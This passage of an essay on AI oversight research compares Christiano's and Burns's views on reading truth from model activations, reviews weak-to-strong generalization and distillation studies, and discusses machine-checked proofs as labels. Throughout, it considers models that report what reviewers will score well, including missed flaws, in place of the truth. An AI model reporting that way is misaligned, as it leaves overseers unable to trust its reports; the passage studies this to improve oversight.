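Christiano accepted that a superhuman model would continue the imagined prompt correctly. He also accepted that it would represent the truth, in a suitably broad sense of "represent". His doubt was about how easy the truth would be to read out. Training favours whatever gives the right output most simply, so he compared two rules that a model could follow:

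- Report the truth.
- Use everything you know to give the answer that scores best.

A rule that reports what is true and a rule that predicts reviewers' scores differ when the model knows of a flaw that reviewers will miss. The second rule has to take account of who is scoring as well as what is true. If truth is a single direction in the activations, the first rule is very short, and Christiano agreed that the model's beliefs would then be fairly easy to extract. But if the truth about superhuman subjects is spread through the network in a complicated way, reading it out could take more work than predicting the score. Christiano did not find Burns's argument very convincing on this point.

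Their estimates were nonetheless close. Christiano thought the odds were better than even that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave his own hypothesis a probability of about 75% to 80%, and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. Most of Burns's probability came from the possibility that researchers could easily change the prompt or the training to make the hypothesis true. The two estimates are therefore not quite about the same claim, since a model could represent the truth after a small change to its training even if saying what scores well were still simpler.

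Christiano said that what would have to happen for every approach to fail seemed "kind of crazy", although he studied such worst cases.

Burns suggested that truth in future models would be like sentiment in current ones, and asked whether Christiano saw a relevant difference. The two do seem to differ, because a film review is positive if nearly every reader thinks it is, whereas a program can be unsafe even if every reviewer thinks it is safe. A feature for sentiment therefore gives the same answers as a feature for what readers think of the sentiment. The simple representation of sentiment in current models is good evidence that truth could also be represented simply, but it doesn't show that a model would represent truth separately from opinion.

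Christiano's comparison favours honesty when the alternative is a complicated calculation of what will score well. Honesty loses that advantage if a reporter can reuse a prediction of human opinion that the network has already made.

### Evidence that better models are easier to read

Some findings suggest that the problem may shrink in certain respects as models become more capable. Belief attributions fit highly capable models better than weak ones, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* adds that capable models are also better at stating what they believe. The researchers inferred a model's belief from many of its responses, then checked how much predictive power remained when they used only its answer to one request for a probability. That single answer accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but was a significantly worse summary for weak ones.

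This eases the worry that capable models will say one thing and act on another. However, the method compares a model's outputs with each other, so a model that relied on expert opinion both when stating a probability and when acting would do equally well.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models can often estimate whether they have answered correctly, and that these estimates improve with scale. If this trend continues, a very capable model might have a clear representation of what it knows. But researchers can score these estimates only on questions whose answers they already know.

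### Students that copied fewer mistakes

The most direct early evidence on growth came from a team at OpenAI that included Burns. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. The team first trained the small model on correct labels for some task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels and scored it against the correct answers. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

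$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

The students were from the GPT-4 family, and some had used many thousands of times more computing power in training than their supervisors. They almost always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

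| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Larger share recovered |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases when the two models were close | Smaller share recovered |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Poor scaling |

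The students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share its wrong answer on at least 10%.

But larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did. This surprised the team, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels and training rewarded it for fitting them. On its face, the result is evidence that imitation becomes less of a problem as models grow.

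In the same experiments, however, when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. It learned the task first and then the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

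The team also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer errors. The reward works when the student's confident answer is right, so, like Burns's confidence test, it would be less useful where the student was also confident about a popular mistake.

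Training the model on the supervisor's flawed labels made correct answers easier to read from its activations. A linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after this training. Training the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. This supports looking for correct answers in a model's activations, even when it has learned to give some wrong ones.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

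The team warned that their setup probably made the problem look easier than it will be. Large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and are good at predicting what people think, but that training gives them no practice at predicting the particular errors of a small model. The fall in copied mistakes could therefore reflect difficulty imitating small models rather than a tendency toward true answers. In early experiments, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate, which fits this explanation.

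The answers may also have been unusually easy to elicit. Pre-training text probably includes simple science questions like those in the datasets, along with human-written answers, but it would not include superhuman knowledge. To get closer to that case, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer vision model that had learned from images without category labels. The newer model did much better than AlexNet. This somewhat eases Burns's worry that knowledge might not be connected to language, but the experiment only tested knowledge of what everyday objects look like.

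The team proposed one check: having third graders supervise the strongest models. That would keep human mistakes in the labels, and adults could still score the result.

### What happens with more labels

Several later studies suggest that students resisted their supervisors' errors partly because they had not seen enough of them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gave students between 8 and 512 billion tokens of training text from their teachers. A student beat a weaker teacher only when the amount of text was limited. With enough text, it got worse again and ended up matching the teacher. According to the paper, a larger student can compute whatever the teacher computes, so it will copy the teacher on all inputs once it has seen the teacher's outputs on enough of them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise finds that an intermediate number of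 labels is best.

According to EleutherAI, the underlying difficulty is that the student must not be too good at predicting its supervisor, which is the task it is trained on. The 2023 result is therefore a fragile reason for optimism. Better models generally need fewer examples to learn a pattern, so they might start copying their supervisor sooner.

The type of mistake the teacher makes also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses a model simple enough to analyse mathematically to study whether a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. If the teacher's error comes mainly from variance, meaning chance features of its particular training data, a well-chosen student can always improve faster. If it comes mainly from bias, meaning a systematic distortion, the student can do so only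 in some settings. If the teacher is already tuned as well as possible, the student can't. Variance corresponds loosely to a reviewer's occasional slips and bias to a misconception that all reviewers share, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that scattered label errors do less harm than predictable ones.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a more hopeful mechanism. In one of their simplified settings, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and gets the hard ones, which the teacher cannot capture, from its own pre-training. Similarly, human reviewers could use obvious flaws to teach a model what "unsafe" means, and the model could then apply the concept to flaws they can't see, as a direct translator would. Their result shows that this can happen, but their student had no ready-made prediction of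 the teacher's opinion to use instead.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student model that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% after training on a teacher model that is right 70% of the time. It considers whether this happens because each model knows things the other doesn't. On this view, a student has least to gain from a teacher whose mistakes it shares. A model that learned from human writing may share many human mistakes.

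The student's ability matters separately from the size of the gap between student and supervisor. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), larger students made better use of a weaker model's preferences. But gains were bigger when the two models were close in size, such as 7 billion parameters each, than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. If models improve while their human supervisors stay the same, the gap grows with every generation. The 2023 study tried to keep each gap small by having each model supervise a slightly larger one. This helped with chess, but only a little with the language tasks in preliminary tests, and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

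None of these studies used a student model that knew more than any human, or labels from people who were sincerely wrong. They show that a capable model can do better than its labels, and that more training on those labels can undo this. They don't show how soon a model that can already predict human mistakes would start copying them.

### Machine-checked proofs as labels

To test a superhuman model directly, researchers need correct answers to questions that people get wrong or can't answer. They have begun to get such answers from mathematics.

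Experts were confident and wrong about the problem of points in a plane. They expected the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points to grow only slightly faster than $n$, as $n$ raised to an exponent that shrinks towards 1. The model that OpenAI described in May 2026 found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works.

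A group of mathematicians checked the model's proof by hand. People can evidently recognize a correct argument for something they had thought false, so human checking is a better source of labels than human opinion. But the label still depends on the mathematicians' judgement of the argument.

A proof checker removes most of that dependence. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a person states a theorem formally, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of whether anybody believes the theorem. In December 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports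 that Lean accepted the central theorem, which gives one counterexample. Mathematicians had not known whether the conjecture was true, so this question is closer to the kind that Burns wanted for his confidence test.

Researchers could use such results in at least three ways. They could check which of several candidate probes gives the proven answers. A single theorem is weak evidence, because a probe that guesses at random has a 50% chance of being right, but its chance of getting 20 independent theorems right is about one in a million. They could train a reporter on proven statements, where copying human mistakes would not be rewarded because the labels contain none. They could also build the prompt in Burns's thought experiment, which was hypothetical in 2022 because nobody had the answers to put in it.

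In all three, as with the flaw in OpenBSD, the model may not know the answer until it has worked it out. Researchers could pick statements that the model proves reliably and read its activations at the end of its reasoning. By then, though, it will also predict that anyone who has followed the reasoning will agree, so the comparison has to be with people who haven't seen the proof.

Human judgement is also needed to decide what the formal statement means. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that it is the theorem people had in mind. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) therefore first checks whether the formal statement matches the standard conjecture and adds no hidden assumptions. Getting this match right is a much smaller task than settling the conjecture, and many people can examine it.

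The larger difficulty is that overseers rarely ask about theorems. They ask whether a program is safe to connect to the internet, whether an agent did what the user wanted, or whether a plan will hurt someone. A proof can show that a program never writes outside its own memory, but "safe" also covers attacks that nobody thought to put in the specification, and no set of axioms can determine what a user wanted. A reporter trained on theorems would have to be honest on these questions too, and as Friedl and colleagues showed, even perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee that. It might learn to report what a proof checker would accept in mathematics and what people believe everywhere else.

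Later events can supply some of the missing labels. Another reader of Burns's proposal suggested applying CCS to undecided scientific statements that experiments will soon settle. Forecasts could be used the same way. These labels arrive late, and many can establish only one of the two possible answers. An attack that crashes a server proves that the server was vulnerable, but a server that has never crashed may still have a flaw, as machines running OpenBSD did for 27 years.
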